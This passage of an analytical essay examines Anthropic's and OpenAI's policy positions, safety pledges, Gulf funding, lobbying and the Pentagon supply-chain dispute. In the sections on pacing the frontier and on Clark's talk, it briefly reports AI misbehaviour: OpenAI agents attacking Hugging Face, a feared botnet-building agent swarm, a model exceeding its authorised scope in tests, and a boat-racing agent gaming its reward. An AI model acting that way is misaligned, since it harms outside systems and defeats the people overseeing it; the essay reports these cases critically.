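The American government has also been an unreliable partner in making the offer. In 2026 it temporarily banned the sale of Anthropic's best models to foreigners, including allies. When Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, Washington had to rush to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

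Amodei replies that even a temporary lead would be valuable, and that the United States can lengthen its lead. In September 2026 he argued that stopping chip smuggling, closing off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights could widen the gap over the next three to five years.

Some people who want a slowdown think America's lead is larger than Amodei says. Ben Vagle argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the supposed Soviet advantage in missiles that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s and turned out not to exist. Mowshowitz also thinks the lead is larger, particularly because a laboratory that can copy the most advanced models may not be able to improve on them alone.

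Anthropic has sometimes weakened that case. In July 2026 it told Washington that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Nayan Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). If so, the United States loses part of its lead each time an American company sells access to a better model, and chip controls alone can't protect that lead.

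### Who would hold the power?

No outside power could check an entente strong enough to isolate every rival. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, made a similar objection about companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, now wanted to help set the speed of a race that Anthropic was winning.

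The Decoder reported that the central demand of Amodei's January 2026 essay was that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He worried that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US government track migrants.

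The entente argument is openly a case for democracies using AI for defence, so a military contract does not contradict it. But Amodei's reply depends on the winner showing restraint, and Anthropic has no power to make a democracy use its lead as he says it should. In September 2026 Trump summarised the contest as "whoever wins AI wins", and a president who thinks of the lead that way may see no reason to share its benefits.

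### Belief, vocabulary and speed

OpenAI changed what it said about China more than Anthropic did. Between June 2023 and July 2024, Altman went from asking Chinese researchers for help to describing a contest that democracies had to win. Joe Biden was still president and DeepSeek's R1 was six months away, so Altman was not adapting to Trump or reacting to R1. Chinese models had improved in that year, and he may have become more pessimistic about Beijing's intentions. But he cited no particular discovery to explain the change, and his new position strengthened the case for the data centres OpenAI needed. His change of view may have been sincere, though there is little evidence for that.

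Amodei's beliefs seem fairly stable by comparison. He wanted to preserve an American lead in 2023 and still did in November 2026. In September 2026 he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Alex Shultz quoted the remark in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) and accused him of agitating for an AI cold war. The word "dominance" was new in 2025, but it was a change of vocabulary for a new audience, and it conceded little, since Anthropic was about to oppose the administration on state laws.

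The companies' own speed changed most. In 2022 Anthropic had kept a finished model off the market. By 2026 it was competing with OpenAI to have the best one, and Amodei conceded in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thought this was justified because a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices by attracting researchers and customers who care about them. He calls this a race to the top. Matuschak had asked for an argument of this kind in 2023, and it has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Mowshowitz objects that it makes rivals race towards more powerful AI as well. Amodei himself says that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull others towards better safety practices, though less strongly, which weakens his reason for being in the lead.

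Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post reproduced by Charles Mok in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), he wrote, without blaming China, that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

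### The promises both companies dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what anyone else was doing. Amodei presented the policy to governments in prepared remarks at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A respectable argument for this change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge, but since then a pause had become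 both more likely and more expensive.

The new condition also did not fit the entente argument very well. That argument is about democracies' lead over autocracies, whereas the revised policy applies to competitors anywhere, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Amodei wrote in November that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means more than a few months, Anthropic would hardly ever have had to pause, even if China were years behind.

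OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The conditions included announcing the change and keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A year later, OpenAI published new principles that left out its charter's promise to stop competing, as Euronews (2026) reported.

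Altman had a reason that went beyond business. On his blog that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and concluded that the technology should be shared widely so that nobody had the ring. Someone who believes that has good reason to oppose the charter's promise to put all of OpenAI's resources behind one leading project.

Still, Altman expected AGI before 2029, so by 2026 the clause's two-year trigger might soon have applied to some company. Anthropic was an obvious candidate. Its founders came from OpenAI, and that September Karpf described it as "beating OpenAI at its own game". Both companies had made promises about a distant situation and removed them as it approached, much as Altman had done with licensing, which is what one would expect under commercial capture.

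### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

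His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They might need government help to do this, because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

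Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. This is a fair case against the six-month pause proposed at the time, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conduct. The company had held Claude back in 2022 and said in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress, so it evidently saw some value in a slower pace then.

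The essay kept the entente's condition. Kumari reports that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. He wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". The New Indian Express called this an unresolved tension, because he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two requests are consistent if controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. They are harder to reconcile in diplomacy, because China would be agreeing to limits while the United States worked to keep it behind.

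Amodei admitted that any agreement with China would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that cheating gave no decisive military advantage. He suggested starting with bans on particular dangerous uses and perhaps working up to a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He compared that limit to the arms-control talks of the 1970s. The New Indian Express replied that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

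Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. The evaluator pledge was specific but did not require OpenAI to slow down. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan, and TVN24 reported that neither had addressed Amodei's demands on China.

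Trump refused to slow AI development, and Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) said Trump's instincts were right. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected from the opposing position after Amodei's second essay and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

### How much of the lead the companies spent

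For two months after the September essay, Anthropic's product releases showed little sign of slowing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* remarked that the company had kept announcing more powerful models, as had its competitors. From mid-October, Anthropic let six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, work inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomed this but reported that their access fell short of the employee-like access Amodei had promised, partly because Anthropic has trade secrets to protect.

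Then on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. He called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said that no incident had caused it.

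Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week wait was between 12% and 23% of that lead. But only Anthropic waited, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The United States as a whole therefore lost little of its lead over China, although Anthropic lost some of its own lead over Google and OpenAI.

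Anthropic's acceptance of a delay is evidence that it is sincere. Its February policy did not require it to pause without a significant lead, and it accepted the delay even though rivals are only a few months behind. A lasting delay would put it at a real disadvantage, though it can end the delay at any time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described such measures as experiments and not permanent commitments.

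OpenAI also slowed down at times. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These delays may have set OpenAI back as much as Anthropic's delays set Anthropic back. But OpenAI was responding to its own models misbehaving, and it did not present the delays as a use of America's lead.

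In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The existing lead over China is too short to provide that time. Tighter controls might eventually lengthen the lead, but he expected them to work over three to five years, and he feared a disastrous swarm within 6 to 12 months. By his own estimates, much of the time the entente was supposed to gain would come too late to prevent that danger.

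The lead has not yet got China to negotiate on the coalition's terms either. In September the White House and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. But at the time Washington was willing to sell China advanced chips and needed its rare earths, the metals used in missiles and electronics. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" because Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths. In the entente argument, the adversary would be isolated and have little to bargain with.

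The second step of the argument went better than the fifth. American companies scaled up quickly and stayed ahead, but no one had the authority to use that lead to slow down on behalf of them all. Anthropic and OpenAI could each delay their own models, but competition law discouraged them from agreeing to do so together, and the president did not want them to. In 2024 Amodei had written about democracies as if they were one careful actor. By November 2026 he was asking Congress to make the companies slow down because he did not trust them, including his own, to regulate themselves.

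## What the companies stood to gain or lose

By the time Amodei asked Congress to restrain AI companies, competition had already pushed Anthropic to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which he disliked doing. He told employees about the plan in a July 2025 message and said the money would probably enrich dictators. WIRED obtained the message and published much of it that month.

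### Money from the Gulf

Amodei's stated reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. He thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up without some of it. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

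Amodei distinguished between taking money from the Gulf and placing data centres there. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because an authoritarian government with the chips on its soil could use them for military power, or as leverage over democracies. A shareholder with a small stake and no say in the company gets only a financial return. But Amodei admitted that an investor who might put in more money later has some influence now, and that the largest investments might come with requests for data centres. He proposed that Anthropic raise what it could while refusing any such requests.

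Amodei also expected accusations of hypocrisy. He argued that a company could consistently want a rule against taking the money and still take it once the rule had failed and everyone else was taking it. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The argument works where abstaining alone would achieve nothing, but it lets a company's least scrupulous rival set the standard. The ban on data centres still limited what Amodei's version allowed.

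OpenAI had already announced Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi, two months earlier. It had also taken money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, in October 2024. But OpenAI had not said it objected to either, and its March 2025 submission to the White House described most of the world outside China as a market.

In its own submission that month, Anthropic had warned that authoritarian regimes were trying to attract American AI companies by promising plentiful energy. It feared that model weights kept in those countries could be stolen, or that the governments there could use their control over the weights against the United States. The warning was about where companies put their technology, so the July message does not contradict it.

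The message is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's treatment of Saudi Arabia. In March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of about 8% in Anthropic, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers. Its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report based on unnamed sources and reprinted in Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). Anthropic lost little money by refusing, because the proceeds would go to FTX's creditors. It also did not exclude all Gulf investors. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of the FTX shares. In 2025 Anthropic sought Gulf investment that would go to Anthropic itself.

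The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September, and MGX helped lead a $30 billion round the following February. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either fund owns. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale discloses only Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, as significant shareholders. The prospectus does not name investors with less than 5% unless they were selling shares.

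### Revenue, funding and policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's revenue figures below are the sums it recorded in each period, taken from the registration statement for that share sale as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. OpenAI's are annualised rates that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, published in January 2026. An annualised rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so at a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid that year.

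| Year | Company | Revenue | Main funding and investors | Policy statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | $2 billion (annualised) | Microsoft, reportedly $10 billion (January) | Asks for a federal licensing agency (May) |
| 2023 | Anthropic | $41 million | Up to $4 billion from Amazon (September) and $2 billion from Google (October) | Asks for a testing and auditing regime (July) |
| 2024 | OpenAI | $6 billion (annualised) | $6.6 billion, led by Thrive Capital, with Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and MGX (October) | Opposes SB 1047 (August) |
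| 2024 | Anthropic | $386 million | $4 billion more from Amazon (November) | Asks for a weaker SB 1047 (July), then tells Newsom it is probably worth having (August) |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion (annualised) | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank (March) | Asks for preemption (March); calls prior approval disastrous (May) |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $3.5 billion, led by Lightspeed (March); $13 billion, led by ICONIQ (September); up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia (November) | Opposes the moratorium (June); endorses SB 53 (September) |
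| 2026 | OpenAI | No full-year figure | $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (February) | Opposes required approval (June); asks for mandatory national rules (September) |
| 2026 | Anthropic | $16.3 billion (first half) | $30 billion, led by GIC and Coatue (February); private round (May); $81.3 billion share sale (November) | Asks for binding rules (June) and an industry slowdown (September) |

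Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in its February 2026 funding round (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*) and at $965 billion in its May round (CNBC, cited in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge caused by a rise in Anthropic's valuation. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and at the end of June the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

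Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers put it under more pressure than its losses do. According to IBTimes UK, an amended filing in November disclosed about $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of sales. Either side can cancel the agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary (formerly xAI), worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. But according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, many portions of Anthropic's agreements require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

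A company with obligations like these needs to grow, and a law that delayed its models could be expensive. Anthropic still asked for such a law in November 2026. Amodei proposed that the law delay its rivals too, which would make the cost to Anthropic smaller.

### How much power the investors have

Amazon and Alphabet will own about 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after the share sale, by Asianet Newsable's count, but that gives them little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the voting power on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance its shareholders' returns against its stated purpose, the responsible development of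 advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

This makes it harder for an investor to order a change of policy. It does less to stop commercial interests from shaping policy without an order. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power, under agreements worth at least $110 billion and about $114.5 billion respectively, and the founders own shares in the company they control. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than a safety body.

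He also read the registration statement as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. The filing, written for prospective investors, seems to have understated what the company was prepared to do.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation, and Microsoft holds about 27%. So an outside investor cannot simply vote through a new policy at either company.

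### Why the dates prove little

Anthropic can look either captured by its investors or principled, depending on which of its decisions is set beside its $30 billion funding round. It announced the round on 12 February 2026, and twelve days later its revised safety policy took effect without the old promise to pause. That timing could suggest that the investors wanted the promise gone. But on the day of the funding round, Anthropic also announced a $20 million gift to a group campaigning for AI regulation, and two weeks after the round it refused the Pentagon's demands, putting its government business at risk.

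Funding rounds were also so frequent that almost any statement would have come shortly before or after one. Anthropic announced large investments in March, September and November 2025 and in February 2026, so no date in that period was more than about three months from an announcement.

Even a real correlation between money and policy may not mean that money influenced policy. A more capable model brings in more revenue and is also more dangerous, so the same model may lead a company to earn more and ask for stricter rules. Claude Mythos Preview could have had both effects. Policy can also influence money, if a company's reputation for safety attracts customers or investors.

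The order of events still provides some evidence. Money that arrived after a company took a position can't have caused it unless the company was expecting the money, which is possible here because companies usually negotiate with investors for weeks or months before announcing a round. Comparing the two companies is more useful than comparing dates. Both raised very large sums in 2025 but took different positions on the moratorium, so fundraising alone can't explain either position.

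### Federal lobbying

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report quarterly what they spend. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar amounts at the beginning and end of the period:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | About $3 million | About $3.1 million |

These sums are small for the industry, in which Meta disclosed more than $24 million in lobbying spending for 2024 alone. They are also small relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic's lobbying spending grew elevenfold from 2023 to 2025 but fell from about 0.7% of its revenue to less than 0.1%.

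The reports list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed, but they don't show how much OpenAI spent on preemption, for example, or Anthropic on chips. Companies also don't have to state which side they took. James O'Donnell, who covered OpenAI's 2024 reports for MIT Technology Review, found two new bills in its filing for the last quarter. One would have set up a government centre for AI research. The other, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would have created shared tests for AI models. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had praised that bill in his August 2024 letter on SB 1047, but the filing doesn't show what the company asked for when it lobbied on it.

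The totals exclude state lobbying, which mattered most for SB 1047 and SB 53 and appears in separate state records. They also exclude advertising and most political donations, which don't count as lobbying.

### Election spending

The largest political sums came from super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants one light set of federal rules instead of state AI laws. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

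Andreessen Horowitz gave as a firm. The Brockmans personally contributed $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. OpenAI did not donate, and in February 2026 it told employees that it would not give to super PACs.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a non-profit led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The group supports candidates of both parties who favour chip export controls and transparency from AI developers, and it opposes preemption without a strong federal standard. It does not have to disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift itself, four months after Sacks had accused the company of seeking regulatory capture.

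A company's own donation is better evidence of its policy than a donation from one of its executives. Brockman's money is relevant because he co-founded OpenAI and helps run it, and the committee he funded, Leading the Future, wanted roughly what OpenAI had asked for in March 2025. But a president's politics can differ from his company's, and OpenAI later endorsed state bills of the kind the committee was created to oppose. Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees should likewise be distinguished from the company's own.

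Anthropic's gift was more than six times what it had spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but less than 0.5 per cent of that year's revenue. A firm could easily pay that much for rules it expected to benefit from, so the amount doesn't help much in judging whether Anthropic was making a sacrifice. Its dispute with the Defense Department put far more at risk.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

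Anthropic said in a statement during the dispute that it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks and that it had supported American forces since June 2024. It signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025.

The talks soured that September over a plan to put Claude on the department's own AI platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic, in a later court petition, said it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

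Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as a violation of rights. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because, he said, current AI systems were not reliable enough to control them, so he could accept such weapons later if the systems became reliable enough. He also said that the military, not a company, should make operational decisions.

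Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, describes wider restrictions. He told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the terms before Anthropic's concessions, or he may read the two remaining limits broadly. The Next Web concluded from emails between Amodei and Michael, which a court released in July 2026, that they had fought over the guardrails, not access to Claude.

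In late February 2026 the department made what it called its best and final offer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under a Korean War-era production law, or to label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. He refused the offer the day before the 27 February deadline.

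### What the government did

Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said that every military contractor would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most customers could carry on as before.

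The department nevertheless kept using Claude for some time. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October.

### Two statutes and two rulings

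The department had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them in August 2026 because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

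On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute concerns the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic reads those words as covering only hostile acts. The majority thought they also covered arranging or controlling how a product works, which Anthropic does openly when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its intentions did not matter.

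Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address. Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage. But the majority had a practical worry that applies even if a company acts in good faith. Unlike a rifle manufacturer, an AI company may be able to change its product after delivery, when the military already relies on it, and the two sides disagreed about what the contract allowed.

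On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could reach any government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the full court to agree to the request because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

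Neither side had moved much by then. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Although one part of the government had blacklisted the company, another was consulting it on AI safety. Two weeks after Michael's statement, Anthropic's representatives attended a White House meeting with officials and the other signatories of the September accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

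### What the refusal cost

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate, not a court award. Because Anthropic is suing over the exclusion, it has a reason to make the harm sound large.

Even if the department had paid all $200 million in one year, the contract would have equalled only about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Sales also rose sharply after the designation. Kahawatungu gives second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, which implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic may still have lost government customers while gaining more elsewhere. It probably gained some goodwill too. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart the weekend after the refusal, and Fortune (2026) reported that employees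 at competing laboratories had signed letters supporting Anthropic.

Amodei did not know any of this when he refused, and his expectations are better evidence of his motives than the outcome. Military contractors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his first announcement, Anthropic could have lost its cloud services as well as its contract. That was a far greater risk than turning away Chinese-owned customers, which had cost it an estimated few per cent of revenue. But Amodei believed the designation was unlawful and may have expected the courts to limit the damage.

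Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms at any time since March but had not done so by late November. It did soften its tone when Amodei apologised for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's employees "gullible".

### OpenAI and the same two limits

OpenAI faced a similar choice. On 26 February Altman told employees that OpenAI would seek the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune. The next night, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. Altman later conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance.

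OpenAI's stated limits now go beyond what Anthropic asked for. In July it said that its Pentagon contracts prohibited mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

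The department punished Anthropic for requesting limits similar to those it accepted from OpenAI. The wording of the contracts may explain part of the difference. The extracts OpenAI published in February permitted all lawful purposes and tied the limits to existing law and military policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use. Judge Lin's finding suggests another explanation, that officials were angry with Anthropic for criticising them in public. OpenAI kept its contract and has so far lost much less than Anthropic over its position.

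OpenAI has made sacrifices elsewhere. For example, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It also backed mandatory shutdown controls and annual independent audits in a letter to Newsom on 20 October. Its limits on military use would face a harder test if the department asked for something that OpenAI's principles forbid but current law allows.

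## How critics and defenders read the record

Opponents of regulation say Anthropic frightens governments into making rules that protect it from competition, while safety advocates say it helped keep those rules weak. Safety advocates say much the same of OpenAI. The companies' defenders answer that a safety-minded developer has to compromise to have any influence.

### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

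Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, started the best-known round of this argument with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and hopes they are clothes on a chair, and said that turning on the light would reveal "true creatures". He pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI had begun writing parts of the software that trains its successors.

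Clark also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI with a boat-racing game. The AI player learned to drive in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thought a language model trained on an imperfect measure of helpfulness had the same problem.

His policy requests were mild by comparison. He wanted companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He also told people who worried about jobs, child safety or misaligned AI to force the companies to publish data on each.

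David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear. He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

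*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his investment firm owned a stake in it. Sacks denied targeting the company and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

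The best evidence for Sacks in Clark's talk is the remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which someone planning to turn fear into regulation might well say. But Clark wanted disclosure rules in place before any crisis, and disclosure can also show that a fear is exaggerated. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called treating safety talk as a mere commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want faster development.

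Sacks's claim about the states is harder to support. Legislators in nearly every state had introduced AI bills by that spring, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 only after its final amendments. Clark had publicly criticised New York's bill.

### Amodei's statement of 21 October

A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said he was correcting inaccurate claims about the company's policies, and did not mention Sacks or Clark's talk.

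Much of the statement described where Anthropic agreed with the administration. Amodei listed its defence contract, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and an energy summit he had attended with Donald Trump. He strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI would probably both help and hurt people. He described the fight over the moratorium on state laws as a disagreement with "a single proposed amendment", and repeated that he preferred one federal standard to many state ones. He cited a study by a conservative think tank to rebut the claim that Claude was unusually biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* presented the statement as an attempt to reassure the government.

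Amodei's concessions were in tone and emphasis. He still defended SB 53 and opposed selling advanced chips to China. But he mentioned Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan but not the company's objection to H20 sales, and he criticised chip sales without saying that the administration had allowed them. He also named none of the catastrophic risks that Anthropic's founders had given as a reason for starting the company. This looks like strategic adaptation, in which a company keeps its requests and drops the arguments its audience dislikes.

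### Do the size thresholds answer the capture charge?

Amodei's main reply to Sacks was that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption to protect start-ups, which were among its most important customers. The measures that Anthropic proposed or took a position on all had some limit of this kind:

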